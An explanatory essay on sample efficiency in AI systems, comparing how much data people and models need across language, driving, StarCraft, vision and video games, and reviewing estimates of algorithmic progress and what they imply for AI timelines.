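# Sample efficiency in AI systems and how fast they could learn new domains

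## What is sample efficiency, and why might it matter for AI timelines?

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The term comes from machine learning but also applies to people: a teenager who can drive after twenty hours of practice is more sample-efficient at driving than one who needs sixty. Current AI systems generally need far more data than people do. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that Flapping Airplanes, a start-up that raised $180 million to work on the problem, puts the human advantage at 100,000 to 1,000,000 times. Sample efficiency bears on AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI systems will reach given levels of capability. A system that learned each new job from as little data as a person needs could spread through the economy much faster than one that developers must train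 in every skill at great expense.

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) defines an algorithm's sample efficiency as 1/*S*, where *S* is the number of samples it needs to reach a given score on a given task. An algorithm that needs twice as many samples is therefore half as efficient. Algorithms can also be compared by the scores they reach with the same data, but scores have no natural scale. For example, it is unclear whether 800 points in a video game show twice the skill of 400.

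The level of skill has to be part of the definition because the ratio between two learners can change with it. Suppose that A and B both learn to sort photographs of skin marks into harmless and suspect (the numbers are invented):

| Accuracy | Photographs A needs | Photographs B needs | B's need as a multiple of A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 80% | 40 | 1,000 | 25 |
| 90% | 200 | 20,000 | 100 |
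| 95% | 1,000 | never gets there | none |

A is ten or a hundred times as efficient as B, depending on the row. At 95% there is no ratio, because B levels off at 93% however many photographs it is trained on. Comparing their scores on the same number of photographs doesn't show this limit. With 1,000 photographs, A scores 95% and B scores 80%, but B could trail by 15 points at that stage even if it would eventually catch up.

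*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) models performance as a curve *f*(*d*) that rises with the amount of data *d* and eventually flattens. A more efficient method reaches the same level with less data, or a higher level with the same data. Two of the paper's models show when a single ratio of old to new data requirements can describe the improvement. If the new method makes every data point worth *a* of the old ones, the curve becomes *f*(*ad*) and the ratio is *a* at every level. If the new method is equivalent to a head start of *c* data points, as when knowledge carries over from another task, the curve becomes *f*(*d* + *c*). A level that used to take *D* samples now takes *D* − *c*, so the ratio *D*/(*D* − *c*) is very large for levels just beyond the head start and shrinks towards 1 for levels that require much more data.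 People come to most tasks with a head start, so comparing AI systems with them at beginner level partly measures what the people already knew.

Sample efficiency is different from computational efficiency, which is how much calculation a learner needs, and a method can use less data but more computation. A program that reads the same ten thousand pages four times needs no new pages but does four times the work of reading them once. Tucker and colleagues point to robotics methods that need little real-world interaction but more computation, because they rely on large amounts of simulation. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, argues that as researchers use up the easy improvements, further gains will increasingly come from spending more computation on each real example.

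### What counts as a sample

Language models learn in four main ways, and the unit of data differs between them.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a language model. The model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The samples in pretraining are tokens, the units of text that the model reads and writes, each roughly three quarters of an English word. The model works through an enormous text collection predicting the next token, and training adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more likely next time.

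Fine-tuning continues training an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as contracts with a lawyer's corrections. One sample is usually a whole worked example, which may run to thousands of tokens and take an expert hours to write. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says the industry that produces this material uses hundreds or more human experts for each skill to write example answers and the rubrics for grading them.

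In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error. It attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers call one complete attempt a rollout. Patel notes that a student might work a textbook problem once or twice, while a widely used training method has the model generate hundreds to thousands of rollouts per task. A set of 1,000 problems with 500 rollouts each therefore contains 1,000 samples if each problem counts as a sample, or 500,000 if each rollout does. Games add other units. One standard test on old Atari games allows the learner 100,000 steps, which equals 400,000 frames or about two hours of play.

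In-context learning changes none of the model's parameters. The model adapts to instructions, examples or a manual in its input, and the adaptation lasts only while that material stays there. A sample here is one example or document in the input, and very few can be enough. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that leading models often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example. They can also use a new programming interface correctly after reading its documentation once.

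### Three quantities that debates confuse

Many disagreements about sample efficiency come from counting different data. One count includes all the data needed to train a system from random parameters. Another includes only the extra data an already trained system needs to learn one more skill. The LessWrong post argues that the same network design can look astronomically inefficient on the first count and remarkably efficient when it adapts from a strong base, in context or through light fine-tuning. It therefore objects to comparing a learner driver's thirty hours with the training of a self-driving car, since the learner also brings nearly two decades of seeing and moving about.

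Patel accepts the distinction for the sake of argument, but argues that even if evolution could account for the trillions of tokens of pretraining, a pretrained model needs a hundred teachers to learn another programming language and an educated person does not. He and the post seem to contradict each other because they have different skills in mind. The post is about picking up a notation, which is a small adjustment to things the model already does, while Patel is talking about professional competence reliable enough to sell. A model could easily learn the notation quickly and the profession slowly, so "data for one more skill" means little unless we specify the skill and the standard it has to meet.

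Measured sample efficiency also depends on whether we count practice that the system generates for itself. For example, a hypothetical robot might learn to load dishwashers from 5 hours with real dishes and 50,000 hours in a simulator, while a person learns in 10 hours. The robot is twice as efficient as the person if only practice with real dishes counts, but about 5,000 times less efficient if all practice counts. If the robot's designers first pretrained it on a million hours of video, a count that starts from nothing has to include those hours, and it should then include the person's childhood too.

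Whether to count simulated practice as data depends on the question. A commenter on the LessWrong post discussed AlphaZero, a program that trained on 40 million games against itself. Even if AlphaZero had needed only 100 games with an outside simulator to learn the rules, and could have played the rest "in its head", the commenter would still consider the 40 million a very important fact about it. Counting every game is reasonable when comparing a machine with a brain. For forecasting how soon AI could do a particular job, it is usually better to count only real-world data, because computers can generate simulated practice at any hour, while hospitals and building sites cannot produce experience on demand. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, uses the real-world count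 for this purpose. A forecast that does so needs a separate check that there is enough computing power for the simulated practice.

### Efficient learning as a definition of intelligence

Some researchers go further and equate intelligence with this kind of efficiency. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill at chess or a video game proves little about a machine, because its developers can reach any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A chess program can play well without the general abilities that a person must use to learn chess and can apply to other things. Chollet therefore proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it received, and how much the test differs from what it practiced.

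The formal version rests on algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. Take the shortest program that solves a task *T* at a required skill level *θ*. The system's priors, *P*, are the share of that program which the system supplies before training. Its experience, *E*, is the relevant new information it receives during training, measured against the length of the same program. Generalisation difficulty, *GD*, is the share still missing when one has both the initial system and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly. If that training program also passes the test, the difficulty is zero. Intelligence over a range of tasks is then

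$$I = \text{Avg}_{T}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\right]$$

where *ω* is the value someone places on the task, *C* runs over the courses of training that bring the system up to the required skill, and *p* is the probability of each course.

This measure differs from 1/*S*. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with *GD* = 0.4, and both start with *P* = 0.2, but one needs *E* = 0.2 and the other needs *E* = 0.6. The fraction is 1 for the first system and 0.5 for the second. The second system needed three times the experience but scores half as much, rather than a third, because the denominator adds prior knowledge to experience. Experience here also means information, so repeating what a system has already learned doesn't increase *E*.

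No general procedure can compute these shortest programs, and Chollet offers the formula as a guide for building tests. In practice, he advises comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge, choosing a skill threshold that all of them can reach, and seeing which reaches it with the least experience. He built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) on this plan, as a benchmark of grid puzzles that each come with about three solved examples.

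Chollet does not claim that his definition of intelligence as efficient skill acquisition is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that this definition covers everything people mean by intelligence, but grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. That weaker claim is enough for forecasting, which concerns what efficient learners could do, whether or not they count as intelligent.

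Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, keep Chollet's emphasis on learning but drop his emphasis on human-like generality. They argue that people are specialists who feel general because they cannot see what they are unable to learn. Even Magnus Carlsen is bad at chess compared with a computer. Instead of artificial general intelligence, they propose a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They measure progress toward this target by how fast a system acquires new skills, and reject Chollet's view that progress should be benchmarked against human intelligence.

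Sample efficiency differs from learning speed. A system trained on a million rollouts run overnight in a data centre has learned quickly, but from a great deal of experience. A system that needs only fifty examples will still learn slowly if each example is a clinical trial. Timelines depend on speed, so sample efficiency matters to them mostly where data is slow or expensive to get.

### The argument from faster learning to shorter timelines

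The case for a rapid spread of AI expertise can be written as three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system can learn a new domain from about as much real-world data as a person needs.
2. Companies can gather that much data quickly in most domains.
3. The system runs faster than a person and in many copies, so it can study many domains at once and put what it learns to work at scale.
4. Therefore expert-level AI spreads across domains within months.

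Forethought defends a version of this for the period after a software intelligence explosion, a hypothetical stretch of accelerating progress in which AI systems improve AI software on roughly fixed hardware. It estimates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, they would produce about 300 years of recorded experience per job. Jobs that only one person holds would take longer, since the AI would have to shadow that person, and firms might refuse to share their data at all. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

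The premise about human-level sample efficiency is the most disputed. Patel sees no clear sign that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years and credits most of the progress to more and better data. Forethought thinks AI will probably match or beat human sample efficiency, but it is unsure that training from scratch will be enough. It thinks in-context learning, synthetic data (training data that an AI system produces) and entirely new methods could also help. Investors are funding attempts to reach human-level efficiency. The Decoder reports that Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher, is seeking up to $1 billion for Core Automation, a company whose models would need 100 times less data. By Flapping Airplanes' estimate of the gap, people would still be 1,000 to 10,000 times more sample-efficient than those models.

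The argument doesn't require AI to learn as efficiently as a person. If a job takes a person three years to learn, 300 years of recordings contain a hundred times that much experience, which would be enough for a learner a hundred times less efficient. A learner 10,000 times less efficient would need 30,000 years of recordings, or about 90,000 people wearing cameras for those four months. It could conceivably be done with accountants, but not with workers in most specialised trades.

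Short timelines don't depend entirely on closing the sample efficiency gap. A company trains a model once and can spread the cost over billions of sessions, so Patel thinks that very inefficient training can still be profitable for tasks that many people do in much the same way. He expects more difficulty with work that regularly involves problems unlike anything in the training data, which he thinks includes software engineering. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

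## How large is the gap between human and AI learning?

Most estimates of the gap start from language because words are easy to count. *The data black hole at the center of AI* assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At sixteen waking hours a day, that comes to roughly 200 million words by age eighteen. Developers train the leading language models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and Patel calls the difference close to a million-fold.

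That figure holds only near the top of his range. Relative to 200 million words, 10 trillion tokens give a ratio of 50,000, 100 trillion give 500,000, and 200 trillion give a million. Many developers keep the size of their training sets secret, but Meta reports about 40 trillion tokens for its 2025 model Llama 4 Scout, a ratio of 200,000. Patel also treats words and tokens as the same unit, but 200 million words are about 270 million tokens, so all of these ratios should be about a quarter lower.

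People hear and read very different amounts of language. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that children hear up to a million words a month, and about 100,000 in the homes with the least talk. Someone from a talkative home who also reads two or three books a week might reach 400 million words by the age of 20, while someone who hears little speech and doesn't read would reach about 30 million. Llama 4 Scout was trained on about 30 trillion words, which is 75,000 times the higher figure and a million times the lower one. Yet Frank points out that even children who hear much less language can learn the rules of a new board game, so the amount of language doesn't seem to limit this kind of learning.

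In 2023 Frank estimated that models such as GPT-3 learn from 1,000 to 100,000 times as much language as people do. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 500 billion tokens, and Llama 4 Scout used 80 times as many. The ratio has grown because developers chose to use more text, and it would have grown even if the models had become better learners.

Dividing one total by the other doesn't strictly measure sample efficiency, because the two learners don't end up with the same skills. A leading model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions on tax law and organic chemistry, which no 18-year-old can do. A person would have to read far more than 200 million words to learn all that. Frank points out that the tests differ too, since researchers often give models complex reasoning tasks but give children simple tasks with plenty of help. He still expects a gap under equal testing, because adults pass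 most of the tests that researchers give to language models. He also compares the two on equal amounts of data. In 2023 he wrote that models trained on a human-sized amount of text could at best produce incoherent autocomplete and could not learn from examples in their input. This is better evidence of a real gap than the million-fold figure, because the model's extra knowledge can't explain the difference.

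### Driving and StarCraft

Patel estimates that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. That is 600 miles at an assumed average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles on public roads, or 330,000 times as far. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving system, or 17 million times as far.

Both ratios are rough, because the companies don't train on every mile their cars drive and Waymo also trains on billions of miles in simulation. Driverless cars are also held to a higher standard, since no company could put one on the road if it drove like a teenager with 20 hours of practice.

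Patel says that even if the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience count as training data, the total is at least three to four orders of magnitude below what Waymo and Tesla have needed. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. At an average of 30 miles an hour, Tesla's mileage represents about 330 million hours of driving, or 3,600 times as many, which fits Patel's claim. Waymo's represents under 7 million hours, only about 70 times as many, and comes near Patel's range only if simulated miles are counted.

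Part of the remaining difference may come from the size of the computer in the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each. A server that runs a leading language model can have around 1,100 gigabytes. The human brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. On the crude assumption that one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the driver's brain is more than 4,000 times larger than the network in the car. Larger networks generally need less data to reach a given level of performance. The companies can run enormous simulators in their data centres, but the network that steers has to fit in the vehicle, so they have to make up for its small size by training it on more miles of driving.

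A bigger computer might not let a car learn as a teenager does. Nobody has shown a general learning program that could train for the equivalent of 16 years on video, games and books and then learn to drive in 20 hours. A useful test would be to give a model too large for any car 20 hours of practice in a driving simulator. If it drove well, the limits of onboard computers would explain much of the gap; otherwise, we would have to look for something missing in the learning method.

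Practice is easier to measure in video games, because the computer records all of it. AlphaStar, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned the strategy game StarCraft II well enough to place above 99.8% of ranked human players. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained it to imitate people by predicting players' actions in 971,000 recorded games, or about 18 years of play at roughly ten minutes a game (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). Imitation alone put AlphaStar above 84% of players.

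Twelve versions of the program then practised for 44 days against one another and against saved copies. Vinyals and colleagues don't give the total amount of play, but their figures allow an estimate. Each version learned from about 50,000 decisions a second and used each decision twice, so about 25,000 a second were new. With about 0.37 seconds of game time between decisions, each version gathered more than 9,000 seconds of play every second. Over 44 days, that is about 1,100 years of play for each version and 13,300 years for all twelve.

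If a person needs 10,000 hours to reach the same level, or 1.1 years of continuous play, then one version of AlphaStar needed about 1,000 times as much practice, and all twelve together needed about 12,000 times as much. The figure for one version is the fairer comparison, because human players also improve by playing against others who are practising, and their opponents' hours aren't counted. An earlier AlphaStar trained for only 14 days, in which each version played the equivalent of up to 200 years, according to a DeepMind figure quoted by bit-tech.

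AlphaStar's ratio also changes with the level of skill. If a person needs 1,000 hours (again an assumed number) to get above 84% of players, the 18 years of recordings are about 160 times as much. AlphaStar relied heavily on the head start from the recordings. In a smaller experiment, the full method reached a rating of 1,540, while a version without any human data reached 149, below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" computer opponent.

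### Do the senses make up the difference?

A count of words leaves out what children see, touch and hear other than speech. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that visual data alone closes the gap. In 2024 he multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second and 16,000 waking hours to estimate that a four-year-old has taken in about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes. A training set of 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, is about 58 times smaller. LeCun has since lowered his estimate for the child. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* gives his newer figure of about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, roughly the same as his figure for all the text on the internet.

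Measurements from animals support the lower figure. Live Science describes a study of guinea pigs, whose retinas each send about 875,000 bits a second to the brain through 100,000 nerve cells. A human retina has about ten times as many of these cells, so the researchers put its output at roughly 10 million bits a second. LeCun's original assumption is equivalent to 80 million bits a second per eye.

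Other measurements differ by a factor of about ten. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* reports averages of 13 and 21 bits per second for two groups of guinea pig cells, but only about 2 to 3 for rabbit cells responding to flashing spots. The total also depends on the point of measurement along the visual pathway. *The restless brain* reports that about a million bits per second leave the retina, but only about 10,000 reach the layer of the visual cortex that receives the signal.

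The table below converts these rates into totals for a four-year-old with 16,000 waking hours and compares them with 40 trillion tokens of text. That text holds about 1.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits of information, assuming four characters per token and about one bit per character. The guinea pig row adds 20% for the second eye, because the two eyes see mostly the same things.

| Basis of the estimate | Bits per second | Bits by age four | Compared with the text |
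|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's 2024 assumption | 160 million | 9 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 58 times as much |
| Guinea pig rates, scaled up to people | 12 million | 7 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 4 times as much |
| Lower estimate for the retina | 1 million | 6 × 10<sup>13</sup> | about a third |
| Signal reaching the visual cortex | 10,000 | 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> | less than 1% |

So a child may take in more visual data than a language model gets in text, or far less. Patel converts sensory input into tokens and estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of them from birth to adulthood. That would still be at least 100 times less data than the models get, and perhaps 10,000 times less. There is no agreed way to convert seconds of sight into tokens of text. A comparison that counts the child's vision should also count the pictures and video that developers use to train many current models.

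Patel's reply to the whole objection doesn't depend on any of these rates. He says people who are blind or deaf may lack skills tied to the missing sense but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. A person blind from birth has received none of the data in the table. If that data made people quick learners, blind people should learn far more slowly, and they don't. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. This point is weaker, because signing is also language and a deaf child in a signing family may get plenty of it.

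Some contact with the physical world may still matter, even if the amount doesn't. Blind people touch things, move around, and hear and feel what their actions do. Frank thinks sensory experience may help by giving words concrete meanings, while a model has to work out what the world is like mostly from text. He also suggests that children get better data, since adults simplify their speech for them and respond to what they say. Children also choose some of their own data. Caroline Rowland, quoted in the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots*, describes them crawling towards new toys and pointing at whatever interests them. An example that answers a question the learner has just asked is probably more useful than a random page of text, but Frank offers this as a possible explanation and doesn't quantify it.

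### What people bring to a new game

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people's prior experience helps them with an unfamiliar task by removing the cues that let them use that experience.

The researchers built a simple game in which a character has to fetch a key and reach a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and monsters. They told players only to use the arrow keys and finish as fast as they could. They then made versions with the same layout, goal and shortest route but a different appearance or different controls. For each version, they recruited 120 new players online and gave them up to 30 minutes.

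| What the researchers changed | Average minutes to finish |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 |
| Rotated the screen, so that things fell sideways | about 3 |
| Reversed the arrow keys | about 3 |
| Made ladders require an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Replaced objects with plain blocks | 4.3 |
| Filled empty space with textures resembling platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Gave objects misleading appearances, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 |
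| Filled empty space and made every platform and ladder look different | 7.6 |
| Hid the plain blocks among decoys | 7.7 |
| Removed all the visual cues about objects together | 20 |

In the last version players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. The 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty, because many players gave up even though the researchers more than doubled the pay.

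To check whether the altered screens were simply harder for any player, whatever they knew, Dubey and colleagues ran a reinforcement learning program on a smaller game with similar changes. Plain blocks, decoys and misleading backgrounds made no significant difference to the program. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attributed this to its neural network, which is designed to treat similar patterns alike wherever they appear. For most of the changes, then, the human players slowed down because they could no longer use what they knew.

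The smaller game also shows how much of the gap this knowledge explains. People finished it in about 3,000 key presses, while the program needed about 4 million, or 1,300 times as many. When the researchers changed the textures so that nothing looked familiar, people needed 6,500 and the program still needed about 4 million, so the ratio fell to about 600. Removing all the object cues from the large game slowed people elevenfold. If it slowed them as much in the small game, they would need about 33,000 key presses, and the program would still need 120 times as many. This extrapolation is rough, since the program couldn't solve the large game.

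Even then, the players knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves a character left, and that a game can be won. The researchers also made a version in which some of this knowledge was useless too, with gravity reversed and the keys scrambled. They had great trouble finishing it themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. Prior experience therefore accounts for at least one order of magnitude of the gap in this game, and probably more, but we can't tell from this experiment whether it accounts for all of it.

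Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, people saw a princess, assumed that she was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards along the way and scored almost four times as high as the people did.

### What evolution could have supplied

Some human knowledge may be innate. On this view, evolution was our pretraining, so it is unfair to count only the data from one lifetime. Patel replies that the genome is too small to carry a trained network. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but it has 3 billion base pairs, and each holds two bits because it can take four values. The total is 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his argument, since the parameters of a leading model fill terabytes. The brain has 150 trillion synapses, so the genome's 6 billion bits amount to one for every 25,000 connections, and many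 of those bits go toward building the rest of the body.

We can also count the genome as data each person receives at birth. Evolution involved an enormous number of lives, but the genome it produced fits in 0.75 gigabytes, less than the 200 million words take up as plain text. Adding that to the human total would hardly change the comparison with a language model.

But this treats all bits as equally useful, and a few lines of instructions on how to learn could be more useful than a large store of facts. Patel himself thinks evolution probably found good settings for learning and good loss functions, which define what the learner tries to get better at. He mentions a conversation with the researcher Adam Marblestone, who considers the loss functions more important. Drives such as hunger, pain, curiosity and the wish for approval might need little of the genome to encode and still direct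 a lifetime of learning towards useful things.

In the video game experiment, a standard reinforcement learning program came nowhere near finishing the smaller game in 10 million steps. Dubey and colleagues then used a program with an added reward for curiosity, which takes very little code, and it finished in about 4 million steps. That program was still 1,300 times less efficient than a person.

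How much knowledge children inherit is less clear. Some researchers believe that infants are born with basic concepts of objects, agents and events. Dubey and colleagues note that by about two months, babies expect objects to hold together, and that the visual knowledge acquired earliest was also the most useful to adults in the game. But Science News' *How do babies learn words?* describes a small model that learned words from a child's experience. A researcher who wasn't involved said that infants may not need much built-in machinery to begin learning words. The model learned only the beginnings of language, so built-in knowledge could still matter for the rest.

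The genome argument therefore rules out humans inheriting the equivalent of a trained model, but not inheriting better learning rules or rewards. If these explain the human advantage, they could fit in a short program and still be very hard to find, since evolution took hundreds of millions of years to develop them.

### Learning one more skill

None of these objections accounts for Patel's point that AI companies still pay hundreds of experts to teach a pretrained model each further skill. He makes a similar comparison with robots. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but companies' robots still can't do complex, open-ended work, even though the companies have collected millions of hours of demonstrations. The hardware is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. However, the operator has spent a lifetime using hands, and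 no robot has had equally good preparation.

The spending on experts shows that AI companies find more data worth buying, but not how little data would be enough. A company that sells one model to millions of customers needs it to handle all their unusual requests, while a new employee only has to satisfy one employer. To measure the gap, someone would have to give a trained model and an educated person the same short course in a skill new to both, and then the same exam.

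### The comparisons side by side

Each ratio below is the AI system's data divided by the person's, so a value below 1 means that the person received more.

| Comparison | Ratio | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Words met by age 18, against 10 to 200 trillion training tokens | 50,000 to 1,000,000 (a quarter lower in matching units) | The senses, and the model's much wider knowledge |
| Words met by age 20, from most to least, against Llama 4 Scout's text | 75,000 to 1,000,000 | The same |
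| Patel's token estimate for all the senses, against training tokens | 100 to 10,000 | Any agreed way to turn sight into tokens |
| Vision to age four, against 40 trillion tokens, in bits | 0.02 to about 280 | How useful the bits are, and the normal intelligence of blind people |
| 20 hours of driving practice, against fleet mileage | 330,000 (Waymo) to 17 million (Tesla) | The teenager's earlier life, the higher safety standard, and the small computer in the car |
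| The same with 16 years of waking life added | 70 (Waymo) to 3,600 (Tesla) | Simulated miles, and how little of those 16 years concerned driving |
| StarCraft at the highest level, assuming 10,000 hours for a person | 1,000 (one version) to 12,000 (all twelve) | The person's general knowledge, and AlphaStar's start from human games |
| A small video game, in key presses | 1,300, or 600 with unfamiliar textures | Everything else that the players knew and the program didn't |
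| Operating a robot arm | None, because the robots haven't reached the person's level | The operator's lifetime of using hands |

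## Has training become more sample-efficient across model generations?

Language models have probably become better at learning from a given amount of text, but the improvement is small compared with the gap between them and people. A rough calculation from a 2026 experiment, explained below, suggests that public training methods needed between a quarter and a half as much text in 2025 as in 2019 to reach the same test scores. The calculation is indirect because researchers have mostly measured progress by how much computation training takes, not how many tokens it uses.

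Dataset sizes can't settle the question. Developers keep training on more text, as these disclosed figures show:

| Model | Year | Training tokens | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (size of OpenWebText, a public collection close to its training text) | 2019 | 9 billion | 0.03 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 300 billion (sampled from a collection of about 500 billion) | 1 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 52 |
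| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | about 40 trillion | 133 |

The table doesn't mean that models became 133 times worse at learning between GPT-3 and Llama 4 Scout. The newer models can do far more, and each further gain in skill takes more data than the last. Researchers describe this with a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error *L* from its number of parameters *N* and its number of training tokens *D*:

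$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*E* is the error that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from having a finite network, and the third is the error from having finite data. If *β* is 0.3, halving the third term takes about ten times as much text, even though the learning method hasn't changed.

Developers also add text because it is often the cheapest way to get a better model. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter used for each token, so a model that uses fewer parameters per token can be trained on more text with the same computation. GPT-3 uses all of its 175 billion parameters for every token. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion per token, according to the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025). Its developers could therefore train it on 52 times as much text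 as GPT-3 with about nine times the computation. Using fewer parameters per token also makes a model cheaper to run after training. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, say that for this reason developers train leading models on up to 100 times more text than would be best if training were the only cost.

Some of the extra text contains facts that a model couldn't learn any other way. No learner, however efficient, can work out an obscure date that isn't in its data. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek claims a lead of 20 percentage points over other open models on a test of factual knowledge. Model size also matters, since the smaller version of DeepSeek's model does much worse on such tests, which the company attributes to its lower parameter count.

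### Saving computation and saving data

Most estimates in this debate are of algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed capability. If this year's methods need a quarter of last year's computation, algorithmic progress was fourfold. A developer could get that saving by training the same network on a quarter of the text, or by training a network a quarter of the size on the same text. Sample efficiency improves only if the amount of text needed falls.

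Saving computation can even require more text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers corrected an earlier rule for dividing a training budget between parameters and tokens. Under the corrected rule, known as Chinchilla scaling, developers train smaller networks on more text and reach the same error with less computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) counts this correction as one of the two algorithmic improvements whose value grew most as training runs got larger.

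Anson Ho gives another example in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review for the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a broad multiple-choice exam after the same amount of training computation. But it has only about an eighth as many parameters, so equal computation implies that it trained on at least eight times as many tokens. This comparison doesn't show whether gpt-oss-20b would have matched GPT-3 with less training text.

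### An attempt to separate parameters from data

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, tried to measure the two kinds of saving separately. They collected results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on predicting text from Wikipedia or from an older benchmark called Penn Treebank. They then replaced *N* and *D* in the scaling law with "effective" quantities that grow with the year of publication, *Y*:

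$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{\alpha'(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)}$$

*Y*<sub>0</sub> is a reference year, and *α′* and *β′* are the rates of progress that the researchers estimate. If effective data doubles every year, 100 billion tokens in 2020 are worth as much as 200 billion were in 2019. Because computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, the two rates combine into a doubling time for effective computation:

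$$\frac{1}{T_C} = \frac{1}{T_N} + \frac{1}{T_D}$$

For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective computation would double every 8 months. Many other pairs would give the same 8 months, including one in which data efficiency doesn't improve at all. Ho and colleagues estimated that effective computation doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

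They also estimated how much each factor had contributed to the fall in error between particular models. For this they used Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over all the orders in which one could add the factors:

| Comparison | More parameters | More data | Parameter efficiency | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 2012 model to a 2018 transformer | 40.8% | 26.3% | 3.7% | 29.2% |
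| The 2012 model to GPT-3 | 48.6% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 16.8% |
| The 2018 transformer to GPT-3 | 56.8% | 35.9% | 0.8% | 6.4% |

Nearly all current language models use a network design called the transformer. In each row, data efficiency contributed about eight times as much as parameter efficiency, which looks like strong evidence that models had become better at learning from data.

The evidence that training has become more sample-efficient is much weaker than it looks. Ho and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish better use of data from better data. If developers in 2021 trained on cleaner text than developers in 2015, the later models would appear to use data more efficiently even if they learned in exactly the same way. Ho adds in his Epoch AI review that the split of the gain between data efficiency and parameter efficiency is unstable. Its confidence intervals are very wide,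 and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the gain to parameter efficiency. The estimate of the total reduction in computation was more stable.

The same kind of analysis gave the opposite answer for image recognition. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that most innovations had reduced the need for computation rather than data. This may be a real difference between the two fields, but it may also reflect how hard it is to separate the two effects using published results.

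### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

| Estimate | What it covers | Saving in computation per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023, judged by text prediction | 3 times (95% interval 1.5 to 64, after an update) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining methods, 2012 to 2023, extrapolated from small experiments | 2.1 times |
| Patel and Han | Public methods and text collections, 2019 to 2025, at small scale | 1.57 times (1.49 to 1.65) |
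| Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI review | All training, including the stages after pretraining | 10 times (80% interval 2 to 50) |

Other studies in the Epoch AI review have central estimates between 3 and 20 times a year, and one range reaches 400. Part of the disagreement comes from thin data. A common method is to find the model that reached some score with the least computation, then see how quickly later models reach that score with less. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and took roughly a fifth of the training computation. Extrapolating from these two models alone would give a 5<sup>12</sup>-fold improvement per year, or about 240 million times.

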